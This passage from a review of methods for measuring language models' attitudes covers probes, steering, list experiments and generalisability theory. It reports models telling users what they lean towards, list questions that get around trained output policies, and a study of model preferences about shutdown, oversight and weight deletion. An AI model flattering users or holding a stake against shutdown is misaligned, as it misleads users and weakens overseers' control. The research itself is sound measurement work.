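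So the hidden states predicted human judgements better than the answers did. But the study provides little evidence that the model forms an evaluation before it answers, because the answer was already in the prompt when Maiya and colleagues read the hidden states. They suggest that their probes may detect whether an answer in the prompt fits what the model has learned, rather than the evaluation the model uses to choose an answer. A second experiment supports this interpretation. They removed the probe's direction at every layer while the model judged chat replies, and the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.03.

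An advantage like this can also come from how researchers split the data. Kirin initially reported that a linear probe picked the reply a person had preferred in 84.5 per cent of pairs. Some of the test examples came from pairs that were also in the training data, and when Kirin held out whole pairs, the figure fell to about 61 per cent. Maiya and colleagues split their data at random, which might allow a similar overlap between comparisons of the same article. However, their label-free probes also worked on datasets that were not used to fit them, which overlap cannot explain.

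Elections provide a standard closer to political attitudes. Ball and colleagues, whose forecasts from internal components were often closer to voter surveys than next-token probabilities were, took those components from the feed-forward network. The network's output in each layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ m(i) v(i)

The vectors v(i) are the same for every prompt, but the weights m(i) depend on the text. To find the vectors tied to a party, the researchers first fitted a probe on the party's positions from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. They selected the vectors most closely aligned with this probe, in either direction, and kept those whose contribution raised the probability of the party's name. They used the average weight on these vectors, adjusted for their alignment, to measure how strongly a description of a voter activated the model's representation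 of the party.

The surveys came from the United States and Britain (2024), Germany and the Netherlands (2021), New Zealand (2020) and Canada (2019). The internal forecast gained most from demographic descriptions, such as age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. Results for opinions were less even, with the internal forecast doing well on political orientation in Britain but much less well in the Netherlands, and better on immigration in New Zealand than in Germany. In most countries its advantage was larger in assistants than in the base models they came from. This suggests that assistant training made the output match real voters less closely, while the internal components kept some of the information the output lost.

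The gains were also largest where the output probabilities were spread out. Ball and colleagues measured this spread by normalised entropy, which is 0 when one category has all the probability and 1 when all categories are equally likely. They recommend using the internal forecast when entropy is above 0.85. With four categories, shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent give an entropy of 0.87. However, their regression of improvement on entropy focused on cases where the internal forecast had already done better than the output probabilities, so it shows when a gain is likely to be large, but not how often to expect one.

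The researchers think the components reflect associations between kinds of people and political parties, which the model learned from text. The forecasts are therefore predictions about voters, and the researchers deny that their results show models "hold" preferences or beliefs.

### Advice from a model that agrees with everyone

The clearest test of output policy keeps the question the same and changes only what the user wants. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, wrote or adapted 220 contested questions on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and trust in AI. Each had two opposing answers. They put the questions to six models in four framings, with a new conversation each time:

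- **Forced choice:** the model has to come down on one side.
- **Advocacy:** the user asks for the strongest argument for a given side.
- **Hypothetical:** someone has asked the user the question, and the user leans to one side and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** the user faces the decision personally and leans to one side.

The model's forced choice, repeated six times, determined what the researchers counted as its own side. In the other framings, they ran each question with the user on either side. Two judge models scored the replies from −4 to 4, and the researchers set the sign so that positive scores favour the model's own side. If s1 is the score when the user names the model's side and s2 the score when the user names the other, then

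own influence = (s1 + s2) / 2

ask influence = (s1 − s2) / 2

A model that argues whichever side it is asked to argue scores 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that always argues its own side scores 4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. In advocacy, all six models were close to the first case, with an average ask influence of 3.87. The table shows how the models differed on policy questions in the hypothetical framing. The fourth column gives the strength of the forced choice on a scale from 0 to 4.

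| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Forced choice | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

All six models can argue either side when asked, so a lack of ability does not explain these differences. Pradhan and colleagues attribute them to output policies that each company's training has set, deliberately or not. Different models can also look alike from their replies alone. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse both usually avoided a verdict, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 per cent.

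The researchers then trained probes on the three open models, Ministral, Qwen and Muse. They labelled each prompt by whether the side it named matched the model's forced choice, and fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states at every layer. They took readings at the last token of the named side and at the point where the reply begins. Ministral's replies followed the user's lean on policy questions almost completely, yet the probe predicted with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53, whether the user's side matched Ministral's forced choice.

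To test whether this signal affects the advice, they steered the models against their own side at two layers. The push was three times the normal gap between the average states for agreement and disagreement. In the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average score moved from 1.29 on its own side to 1.76 on the other side. Ministral's advice also reversed, while Muse's barely moved. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at this strength, but halving the push left 96 per cent usable and still moved the advice in the same direction. Pushes of the same strength in random directions did not reverse the advice.

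The same steering left advocacy almost unchanged. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models compute their own side in every framing, and that the output policy determines whether they use it. The steering test supports this conclusion less than it appears to. When a model had to argue against its own side, the researchers steered it towards agreement with the request, but it was already arguing for the requested side at nearly full strength, so steering could hardly strengthen the argument. Steering towards disagreement would be a harder test, because a model that didn't use the signal should still argue just as well.

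Advocacy also changed somewhat. The score for Qwen's own influence rose from 0.03 to 0.50. The researchers steered only one reply in each pair, so if the unsteered replies stayed the same, the steered ones must have moved by almost a full point.

Pushing along the direction changed the hypothetical replies, but deleting it did not. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the model stores the same information in several places, so the remaining copies still shape the replies. Alternatively, the model's ordinary advice may not depend on this direction, and may change only when the push is unusually large. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not show whether the direction normally affects the advice.

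### Labels that come from answers

The forced choices used to train the probe determined which side counted as the model's own. Those choices are also answers, so any bias in them can carry over into the probe.

The design removes several of these biases. The prompts stated both sides in full sentences without letter labels, and the researchers balanced the order of the sides. Repeating each choice six times reduced the effect of sampling. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.98, and the researchers dropped the 13 model-question pairs, out of 1,320, in which the choices split evenly.

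None of these measures removes the output policy's influence on the forced choice. Suppose training has taught a model to pick the more respectable side when forced to choose, and it does so on 45 of 50 questions. If those choices are the probe's training labels, a probe that detected only which side was more respectable would match 90 per cent of them. The researcher would report that the probe had found the model's private position, although it had learned from answers the output policy had already shaped.

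Transfer tests rule out some simpler explanations. Pradhan and colleagues found that a probe fitted on one framing also worked on the other two, and that the fitted directions were similar, so the probe had not just learned the phrasing of one kind of request. A probe fitted on four subject areas also worked on the fifth, which means it had not just learned vocabulary about student debt or code reviews. But the directions fitted in different areas differed, so no single direction seems to carry the signal everywhere.

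But all of these tests used forced choices as the correct answers. A probe that detected respectability could pass every transfer test, because respectability would carry over from a hypothetical question to a personal one, and from student debt to workplace honesty. It could also pass the steering test, because pushing a model away from the respectable side might reverse its advice. Pradhan and colleagues define a model's position as its forced-choice behaviour, not as a belief, and acknowledge that their probe may partly track a general assistant persona.

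Taking labels from elsewhere avoids this problem but changes what the probe measures. The harmless pairs in Tang and colleagues' study have undisputed answers, but the method assumes that "positive" means the same for a country as for an emotion. A probe trained on human ratings learns to predict the raters, and one trained on party platforms learns to recognise the parties. To better test the hidden-position claim, researchers could train a model to favour one side, then train it to choose the opposite side in forced choices, fit a probe on those choices, and see which side the probe picks out.

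### Indirect questions

Pradhan and colleagues knew each model's side from its forced-choice answers before they fitted a probe. The probe added evidence that the model encodes this side during replies that do not express it, but the forced-choice answers were enough to identify the side. Activations would be more useful if those answers also failed to show a model's leaning, though a different kind of question might still reveal it.

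Social scientists face the same problem with people who will not admit to an unpopular view, and one of their solutions is the list experiment. Respondents see several statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. A random half of them see one extra, sensitive statement. The share who agree with it is then

approval = average count with the statement − average count without it

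If the averages are 2.6 and 2.0, for example, 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. The calculation assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the others.

Chupilkin tried this in *Hidden Topics* (2026) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list had two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The sensitive statements said that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Each model answered each version of the list 100 times at a temperature of 1, with the statements in random order.

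All three models' counts implied some approval of mass surveillance, but only Sonnet's and Gemini's implied some approval of the other three statements. When Chupilkin asked directly for a yes or no, Sonnet approved of none of the four statements, and Gemini and GPT-5 approved only of surveillance. When asked to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, the models gave some intermediate scores, but only Gemini and GPT-5 scored any statement above 50, and only the one on surveillance. The list therefore recovered approvals from Sonnet and Gemini that direct questions had missed, without access to hidden states.

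A list protects human respondents because nobody knows which of the ordinary statements they accept. That protection cannot explain the models' answers, because the ordinary statements here are facts, and a model that knows them should count two. A count of three then reveals approval of torture almost as plainly as a "yes" would. If the models count correctly, their list answers probably differ from their direct answers because of the form of the reply. Training may have taught them to avoid endorsing torture in words but not to avoid the number three. The list experiment would then be a way around one output policy, and it might stop working if a company trained its models on such lists.

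Chupilkin checked whether models report higher numbers for longer lists by adding "The Sun rises in the West" instead of a sensitive statement. The counts did not change. But this statement is plainly false, whereas the sensitive ones make the weak claim that something "can sometimes be justified". A model that accepts almost any claim of that form when counting would produce the same results. A harmless statement with the same wording, such as "Being late can sometimes be justified", would be a better control. Agreeing that torture can sometimes be justified is also a much weaker position than approving of torture.

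Other work suggests that list experiments do not always help. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Across nine evaluations, the models' direct predictions correlated with measured behaviour at only 0.04. A list experiment large enough to detect an effect recovered nothing where direct predictions had failed. Asking the model which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour worked better, with a correlation of 0.22.

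This improvement may not come from knowledge the model has about itself. Direct questions about "capable AI agents in general" reached a correlation of 0.16 without mentioning the model, and Blandfort and Pawar argue that models mostly know how AI assistants tend to behave. Their study concerns predictions of behaviour, not approval of policies, so it does not contradict Chupilkin's results. But it shows that an indirect question can recover more information than a direct one without revealing anything specific to the model.

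None of these studies directly compares probes with list experiments. Chupilkin used closed models, which rules out probes, and Pradhan and colleagues took their labels from forced choices rather than list experiments. Researchers could run a list experiment on an open model, then test whether a probe trained on other material predicts the approvals the experiment finds. This would show how much the activations add.

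## Errors that probing introduces

Reading hidden states avoids the model's preference for certain answer letters and much of the trouble with refusals, but probing introduces errors of its own. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the attitude, an attitude that belongs to someone other than the model, or information that the model never uses. Its measured accuracy may also be too high because of a mistake in the test, or close to chance because the test was too small.

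### Topics and other correlates

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of texts. In the worked example about a carbon tax, the texts in favour had the vectors (4, 1) and (6, 3), the texts against had (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the score was 3h1 − h2 − 8. Suppose the second number rises when a text dwells on taxes, and the researcher took the texts against from a taxpayers' newsletter and the texts in favour from a nature magazine. That adds 6 to the second number of the texts against, which now lie at (1, 8) and (3, 10). The difference of means becomes (3, −7), and the new probe is

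score = 3h1 − 7h2 + 28

It still classifies all four texts correctly, with scores of 33, 25, −25 and −33, and it would probably do just as well on held-out texts from the same two publications. But it gives −17 to an economist's case for the carbon tax, at (6, 9), and 17 to a text that attacks the policy but hardly mentions taxes, at (1, 2). Both classifications are wrong, and the original probe would have gotten both right.

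Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, deliberately produced this error in probes for gender. They picked training sentences so that one gender appeared mostly with professions and the other mostly with character traits, then tested the probes on balanced sentences. AUC fell from 0.699 with no correlation to 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8. Results at the correlations in between came from single draws and were noisy, so only the overall drop is informative. When every sentence named a gender outright, the probes scored so close to 1 that no damage was visible.

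The best protection against a probe that learns topic instead is a contrast set in which every topic appears equally often on both sides. A researcher can also compare the probe's accuracy with that of a simple rule. Kirin trained probes to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The best linear probe was right 61.5 per cent of the time, and choosing the longer reply was right 51.8 per cent of the time, so length alone does not explain the probe's success.

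The control task is a more general check. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control, they assigned each word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the categories are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's category. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

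| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising. Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

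*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, published a year earlier, because the best probe for that task is one that only memorises each word's category. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same category, so the control is not much like a language task.

Random labels would not have exposed the faulty carbon tax probe either. A probe with two weights cannot memorise many texts, so it would score near 50 per cent on random labels and look highly selective even though it was detecting the topic. Kim and colleagues, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues, used shuffled labels, which likewise rule out memorising but not the possibility that a probe detects something correlated with the attitude.

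A probe can score well by detecting a correlate of its target, and a control can reveal this only if it preserves the correlation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. A probe fitted to the shuffled labels can learn only that earlier states succeed more often. All 50 of the real probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

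The same design works for topics. Suppose 90 per cent of the texts about taxes are against a policy and 90 per cent of the texts about nature are in favour. The researcher shuffles the labels within each topic and fits a second probe. If the original probe detects only the topic, both probes reach 90 per cent accuracy. If it detects the stance, it can reach 100 per cent while the second probe stays at 90.

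### Probes that miss the word "not"

Negation provides another test, because it reverses the attitude without changing the topic. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann reported training probes on Llama 30B to tell true statements from false ones about subjects such as cities, animals and companies. The probes did well on new subjects, but five of the six did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignores "not" would produce this result, because if it is right about 80 per cent of the original statements, it is right about only 20 per cent of their negations. Adding other negated statements to the training data helped little. The probes had probably learned something that went along with truth in the training set, such as whether a sentence resembles one in a textbook.

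Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested negation on statements closer to attitudes. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements about social groups. Some pairs differed only by a "not", and others were worded independently, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The word "not" appeared about equally often on both sides, so its presence did not give the answer away. They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and fitted a label-free probe, which learns to give high scores to one ending and low scores to the other. Then they measured how often the probe accepted or rejected both statements in a pair:

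contradiction index = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, and "No" the remainder each time, the index is 0.20. If the probabilities of "Yes" are instead 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77.

A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, this shifted the index by 0.322 on average, while the two ways of writing the pairs differed by only 0.073, so these probes did respond to the meaning of "not". But the comparison included only layers where the probe was at least 62.5 per cent accurate, which left out almost half the layers of the larger models and about four fifths of those in the smaller ones. Because only some layers support a probe that handles negation, a researcher using an attitude probe has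 to test the chosen layer by negating the held-out statements and checking whether the scores change sign.

### Whose attitude the probe reads

A probe can track a real attitude that isn't the model's own. A prompt may contain the attitudes of a quoted writer, the user, and a character the model has been told to play. Each helps the model predict what comes next, so the model may represent all of them.

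Tam trained a probe for party on politicians' tweets, using each politician's party as the label, so the probe learned to recognise the author's party. But Tam presents the result as evidence of how models encode information about their users. Each tweet appears on its own, with no user separate from the author, so the data can't distinguish between the two.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) applies the same direction to the model instead of to authors. The researchers gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and "The best way to cook a steak is...", to the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each hidden state along the direction from the tweets, on which Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080. A negative score on the abortion prompt could mean that the model leans left, or it could mean that Democrats use the phrase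 "abortion access" more often, in which case the score reflects the prompt's wording. Comparing the two versions on the same prompt removes the effect of wording, but only if the direction, which came from the assistant version, means the same thing in the base model.

To tell these attitudes apart, a researcher has to vary one and keep the others fixed.

| Whose attitude | What to vary | What to keep the same |
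|---|---|---|
| Author | The stance of a quoted text | User, instructions and question |
| User | What the user reveals about their own views | Quoted text, instructions and question |
| Character | The person the model is told to play | Quoted text, user and question |
| Model | The side the question names, or the model's training | Quoted text, user and instructions |

To apply the test to Tam's probe, a researcher would put a tweet in a message from a user who states a party and asks for a summary. As an invented example, suppose a Republican's tweet scores 0.08 when the user is a Republican and 0.06 when the user is a Democrat, and a Democrat's tweet scores −0.06 and −0.08. Changing the author's party then moves the score by 0.14 and changing the user's party moves it by 0.02, so the score depends almost entirely on the author's party.

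The model's own attitude is the hardest to isolate. A probe needs two groups of examples that differ in the attitude being measured, but a model's leaning on carbon taxes, if it has one, is the same in every prompt about carbon taxes. Pradhan and colleagues created a difference by changing which side the prompt named. Tang and colleagues created one by comparing a model with a version trained further on far-right posts, but Tam's tweets contain neither kind of difference.

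Steering the model along the direction doesn't show whose attitude the direction represents. If it represents "a Republican wrote this", steering along it should produce Republican text that cites Republican sources. Tam observed this, but a direction for the model's own views would produce much the same result.

### Information the model does not use

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a large catalogue of what networks encode, and warn that the presence of information needs careful interpretation. A hidden state can carry a fact simply because the fact was in the input and no layer in between erased it. The probe was trained to find that fact, but the later layers may not have learned to find it.

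Deleting the probe's direction, as Tam did, can fail as a test of whether the model needed an attitude. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why with an example. Suppose a hidden state stores an attitude y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number just as accurately as the old probe read it from the first. The model's answers change if later layers use the first number, but not if they use the second. The hidden state still contains the attitude in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needed it.

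Jiang found the same pattern in small models that track simple quantities, such as how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. After the deletion, new probes were as accurate as the old ones, with accuracy of 1.000 before and after in one case, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another.

A stronger test keeps fitting new probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting many directions damages any model, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random ones for comparison. On two of the three tasks, deleting a single direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, which would normally suggest that they did not use the information. Deleting the whole set reduced their accuracy above chance by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while deleting the random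 sets reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent.

Tam, Pradhan and colleagues, and Maiya and colleagues each deleted only one direction, so the weak effects they found do not show that the models ignored the information.

Repeated deletion removes only what a linear probe can detect, and a model may use information stored in a more complicated form. In one of Jiang's runs, a new probe scored only 0.514 after deletion, where chance is 0.5, yet the model still solved the task. Information is also harder to remove from larger models. In pretrained models with 768 numbers per hidden state, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 deleted directions. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per state, and nobody has shown how many directions a political attitude would take up in it.

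Researchers steer a model to test whether changing the information changes the output, but the direction that reads an attitude best may be a poor one to steer along. In the earlier invented example about tweets, the fitted probe was (−1, 1), and its negative weight on the first number served only to cancel the variation the two numbers shared. Steering along the probe towards "Republican" therefore lowers the first number, even though Republican tweets averaged 4 on it and Democratic tweets averaged 2.

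Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these extremes:

d(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ1 − μ0)

Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix, which treats all the numbers alike. A small λ gives a direction that avoids noisy combinations of numbers, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. The experiments covered truthfulness and review sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, each push was scaled to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

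The best probes classified better than the difference of means, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 against 0.60 to 0.89. But in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering lay closer to the difference of means than to the probe. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering along the difference of means, while for sentiment the two worked about equally well. If steering along a fitted probe has no effect, a researcher should therefore try the difference of means before concluding that the model doesn't use the information.

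A successful push needs a comparison too. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The share of these questions on which the models abstained rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random pushes with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, and stronger random pushes had more effect. Almost any disturbance can change an answer that is nearly tied with another, and a model's opinions on contested questions may often be nearly tied. Jiang also cites Makelov and colleagues, who found that a push can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Showing that the model relies on a direction therefore takes more evidence than showing that steering along it changes the output.

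### Inflated scores

Kirin's study of preferred replies is a useful example because it includes a correction to its own result, from 84.5 per cent in April 2026 to 61.5 per cent in November. The study used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token.

The error came from how the test examples were made. Each pair of replies produced two examples: the hidden state of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one, and the same difference with its sign reversed. The probe had no constant term, so if it gave the first example a score of 2, it gave the second −2. Kirin had divided the examples into training and test sets at random, so many test examples were sign-reversed copies of training examples. Once the probe had fitted the training examples, it classified their copies correctly too.

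The same mistake pushed another probe, which scored single replies, below chance. For 74 per cent of its test replies, the training data contained another reply to the same conversation with the opposite label. The probe matched each of these replies to its conversation and gave it the other reply's label, so it was right only 21.75 per cent of the time. Kirin took the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. The gap shrank to 0.7 points when both replies in each test pair were kept out of the training data and both probes ranked the same pairs.

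Kirin had also trained a larger network, which reached 95.2 per cent accuracy in a test that always showed the preferred reply first. Its accuracy dropped to 19.2 per cent when the order was reversed. The network had learned to favour the first reply, much as a language model may favour the first option in a survey. Averaging over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7 per cent.

Mistakes can also lower a probe's measured accuracy. An intermediate correction cut long conversations off at 384 tokens, which removed the replies from 615 of 8,000 pairs. Kirin's program counted these pairs as errors, so the probe's accuracy was four to five points too low.

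Contrast sets for attitudes usually consist of pairs as well, so they need the split by pair that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used. Tweets similarly need to be split by politician, because one politician's tweets share names, places and slogans, and a probe trained on some of them may identify the politician in the rest.

A perfect score can also come from an easy test. Hai and Li fitted probes for gender, race, religion and age to six open models. When every sentence named the group, all 24 combinations of attribute and model had an AUC of 1.000, although the groups were almost five times as far apart in some combinations as in others. Contrast sets in which every text states its position outright probably have the same problem. A high score on them shows that the probe can recognise an explicit statement, but is little evidence of how it would do on ordinary text.

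### Null results

In ordinary text, many sentences carry no sign of the attitude, like the tweets without political content. If a share α of the texts does carry one, and the probe reads those perfectly, Hai and Li's formula for the best possible AUC reduces to

AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

With α at 30 per cent, the limit is 0.755. The probes reached 0.67 to 0.73 in this condition, with 300 texts. A more complex probe would not raise the limit, because the other texts contain nothing for a probe to detect.

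A low AUC may therefore mean that the model doesn't encode the attitude, or that the test had no chance of detecting it. The AUC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ = √((n1 + n0 + 1) / (12 n1 n0))

where n1 and n0 are the numbers of test texts in the two groups. With 50 in each, σ is 0.058, so the AUC has to exceed about 0.595 to count as better than chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Now suppose only one text in twenty expresses an opinion on abortion. Even a perfect probe would have an expected AUC of 0.549 and would usually fail the test. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the researcher would need about 870 texts. The real number would be higher, because probes learn imperfectly from limited data and because cross-validation makes the AUC more variable. In Hai and Li's simulations, it increased the standard deviation by 17 to 31 per cent.

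They recommend reporting a null result from such a small test as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". A researcher can do this calculation before collecting any texts, using an estimate of how many of them will express the attitude.

### Access to the weights

Probing, deletion and steering all require access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training), which the developers of the leading commercial models keep private. Timoneda questioned GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 about abortion and gun control, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could fit a probe to examine the internal representations behind the models' refusals. All the probe studies described here used open models, many with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

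Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between open models by using neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUC of probes trained directly on the second model. But fitting the map requires the hidden states of both models, so an outside researcher could not use this method to transfer a probe from Llama to Claude, whose hidden states are not public.

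## How far each measurement depends on wording

Like a survey question, a probe still depends on words that a researcher chose, both in the contrast set and in the prompt whose hidden states the probe reads. If another sensible wording would have changed the result, the result reflects the wording as well as the model. In 2026, researchers applied generalisability theory, which quantifies this dependence, to both answers and probes.

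### Generalisability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for tests and ratings of people. It starts with the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are supposed to tell apart. Here, that usually means the models. A facet is any condition of the measurement that the researcher could reasonably have set differently, such as the wording of the question or the run in which the model answered it. With wording and repeated runs as the facets, each score is a sum:

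score = overall average + model + wording + model × wording + residual

Suppose two models rate a carbon tax from 0 to 10 under two wordings. If the first model gives 8 and 6 and the second gives 5 and 3, the second wording lowers both ratings by two points, and the first model stays three points ahead. If the first model gives 8 and 3 and the second gives 5 and 6, their averages are equal, and which model rates the tax higher depends on the wording. This is an interaction between model and wording. The residual covers variation between repeats of the same question and anything else the other terms leave unexplained.

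A researcher who puts every wording to every model several times can estimate how much of the variance comes from each term. These amounts are the variance components, written V below, and they give the generalisability coefficient:

coefficient = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × wording)/w + V(residual)/(w × r))

Here w is the number of wordings the researcher averages over, and r is the number of runs per wording. The coefficient is the share of variance in the averaged scores that would remain with new wordings and runs, and researchers often aim for 0.80. The formula omits V(wording) because a shift that affects all models equally does not change the differences between them. V(wording) does matter when the researcher is interested in the score itself, such as whether it shows a model to be for or against the tax.

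If all three components in the formula equal 1, one run of one wording gives a coefficient of 1/3, or 0.33. Ten runs of that wording raise it to 1/2.1, or 0.48, while ten wordings with one run each raise it to 1/1.2, or 0.83. Both designs take ten runs, but repeating one wording doesn't reduce the error from the interaction.

Repeating a prompt can therefore make a measurement look more reliable than it is. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated the scores that three models might give to 120 short texts under four wordings of the instructions. The study measured the texts rather than the models, so differences between models counted as error, as did differences between wordings. Repeated runs of one model with one wording typically agreed at 0.93, but the coefficient for that setup was only 0.74 once both sources of error were included. A high coefficient doesn't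 establish validity either. Kishore gave all the simulated models a bias towards longer texts, and the formula counted that bias as part of the signal.

### Fifteen outcomes in five formats

By 2026, studies of what models prefer for themselves conflicted. One group reported in 2025 that models' preferences are coherent, and another found no coherent preferences in 54.2 per cent of the cases it tested. The two groups had used different models, outcomes and prompts, so nobody could tell which difference explained the conflicting results. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the method of measurement.

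The 15 outcomes included shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations. Hung put them to eight models in five text formats, with five repeats of each:

- a choice between two described states
- an offer of points, with the intensity of the outcome given in numbers
- the same kind of offer, with the intensity given in words
- a request for the rate at which one outcome trades against another
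- a request to predict a choice the model was about to make

For the offers of points, the score was the intensity at which the model stopped taking them. The five formats use different units, so Hung standardised the scores within each combination of model and format. This removes any overall difference between models and leaves each model's profile, or how it orders the 15 outcomes.

| Source of variance | Component | Share of total |
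|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Format × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model × format × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual (differences between repeats) | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Two of these rows measure how the models' profiles differ. Model × outcome is the part of the difference that stays the same across formats, and model × format × outcome is the part that changes. The part that changes makes up 87.6 per cent of the two combined (0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279)). Some of that could arise by chance, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the format had no effect. In these simulations, this share averaged 27.8 per cent and never exceeded 44.2 per cent.

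The coefficient uses the same components, with model × outcome as the signal:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

A single run in a single format would give a coefficient of only 0.051. To reach 0.80, the error terms must add up to no more than a quarter of the signal, or about 0.0070. With five repeats, each format contributes an error of 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 = 0.2619, and averaging over n formats divides this by n. So n must be at least 0.2619 / 0.0070, which is 37.5 before rounding, or 38 formats. Even with unlimited repeats, 29 formats would be needed.

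Those formats would also have to differ from one another as much as Hung's do. Averaged over the models, the direct choice and the predicted choice ordered the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two offers of points correlated at 0.86. But the direct choice had a correlation of only 0.01 with the offer in numbers and −0.29 with the offer in words. A researcher could therefore write several versions of the direct choice, find that they agree, and learn nothing about the other formats.

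The coefficients behind this average varied widely by outcome. For human oversight the coefficient was 0.894, so the order of the models, from most to least accepting, was largely the same across formats. For four outcomes, including deletion of the model's weights and loss of memory, it was zero. Within individual formats, the models differed more on deletion than on any other outcome, but the coefficient was zero because their order changed from format to format.

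These estimates rest on five models, because the analysis needs a score in every cell. Hung excluded Hermes 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1 70B, which gave usable answers to 37.1, 63.3 and 91.1 per cent of the scored prompts respectively. Claude refused 18.4 per cent of the time, and every usable exchange rate it gave was zero. The result therefore describes the models that answered most readily. Leaving out any one of the five changes the 87.6 per cent figure to between 78.4 and 92.5 per cent.

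A more serious objection is that the formats may measure different things. Kishore points out that a paraphrase is a different instrument if it changes what the question measures. A model might give up little to avoid shutdown and still rank shutdown last in a direct choice, and the two answers would be consistent. Hung's result is strong evidence against reporting "the model's preference" from one format, but it does not show that each format is unreliable at measuring its own narrower target.

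### Smaller changes of wording

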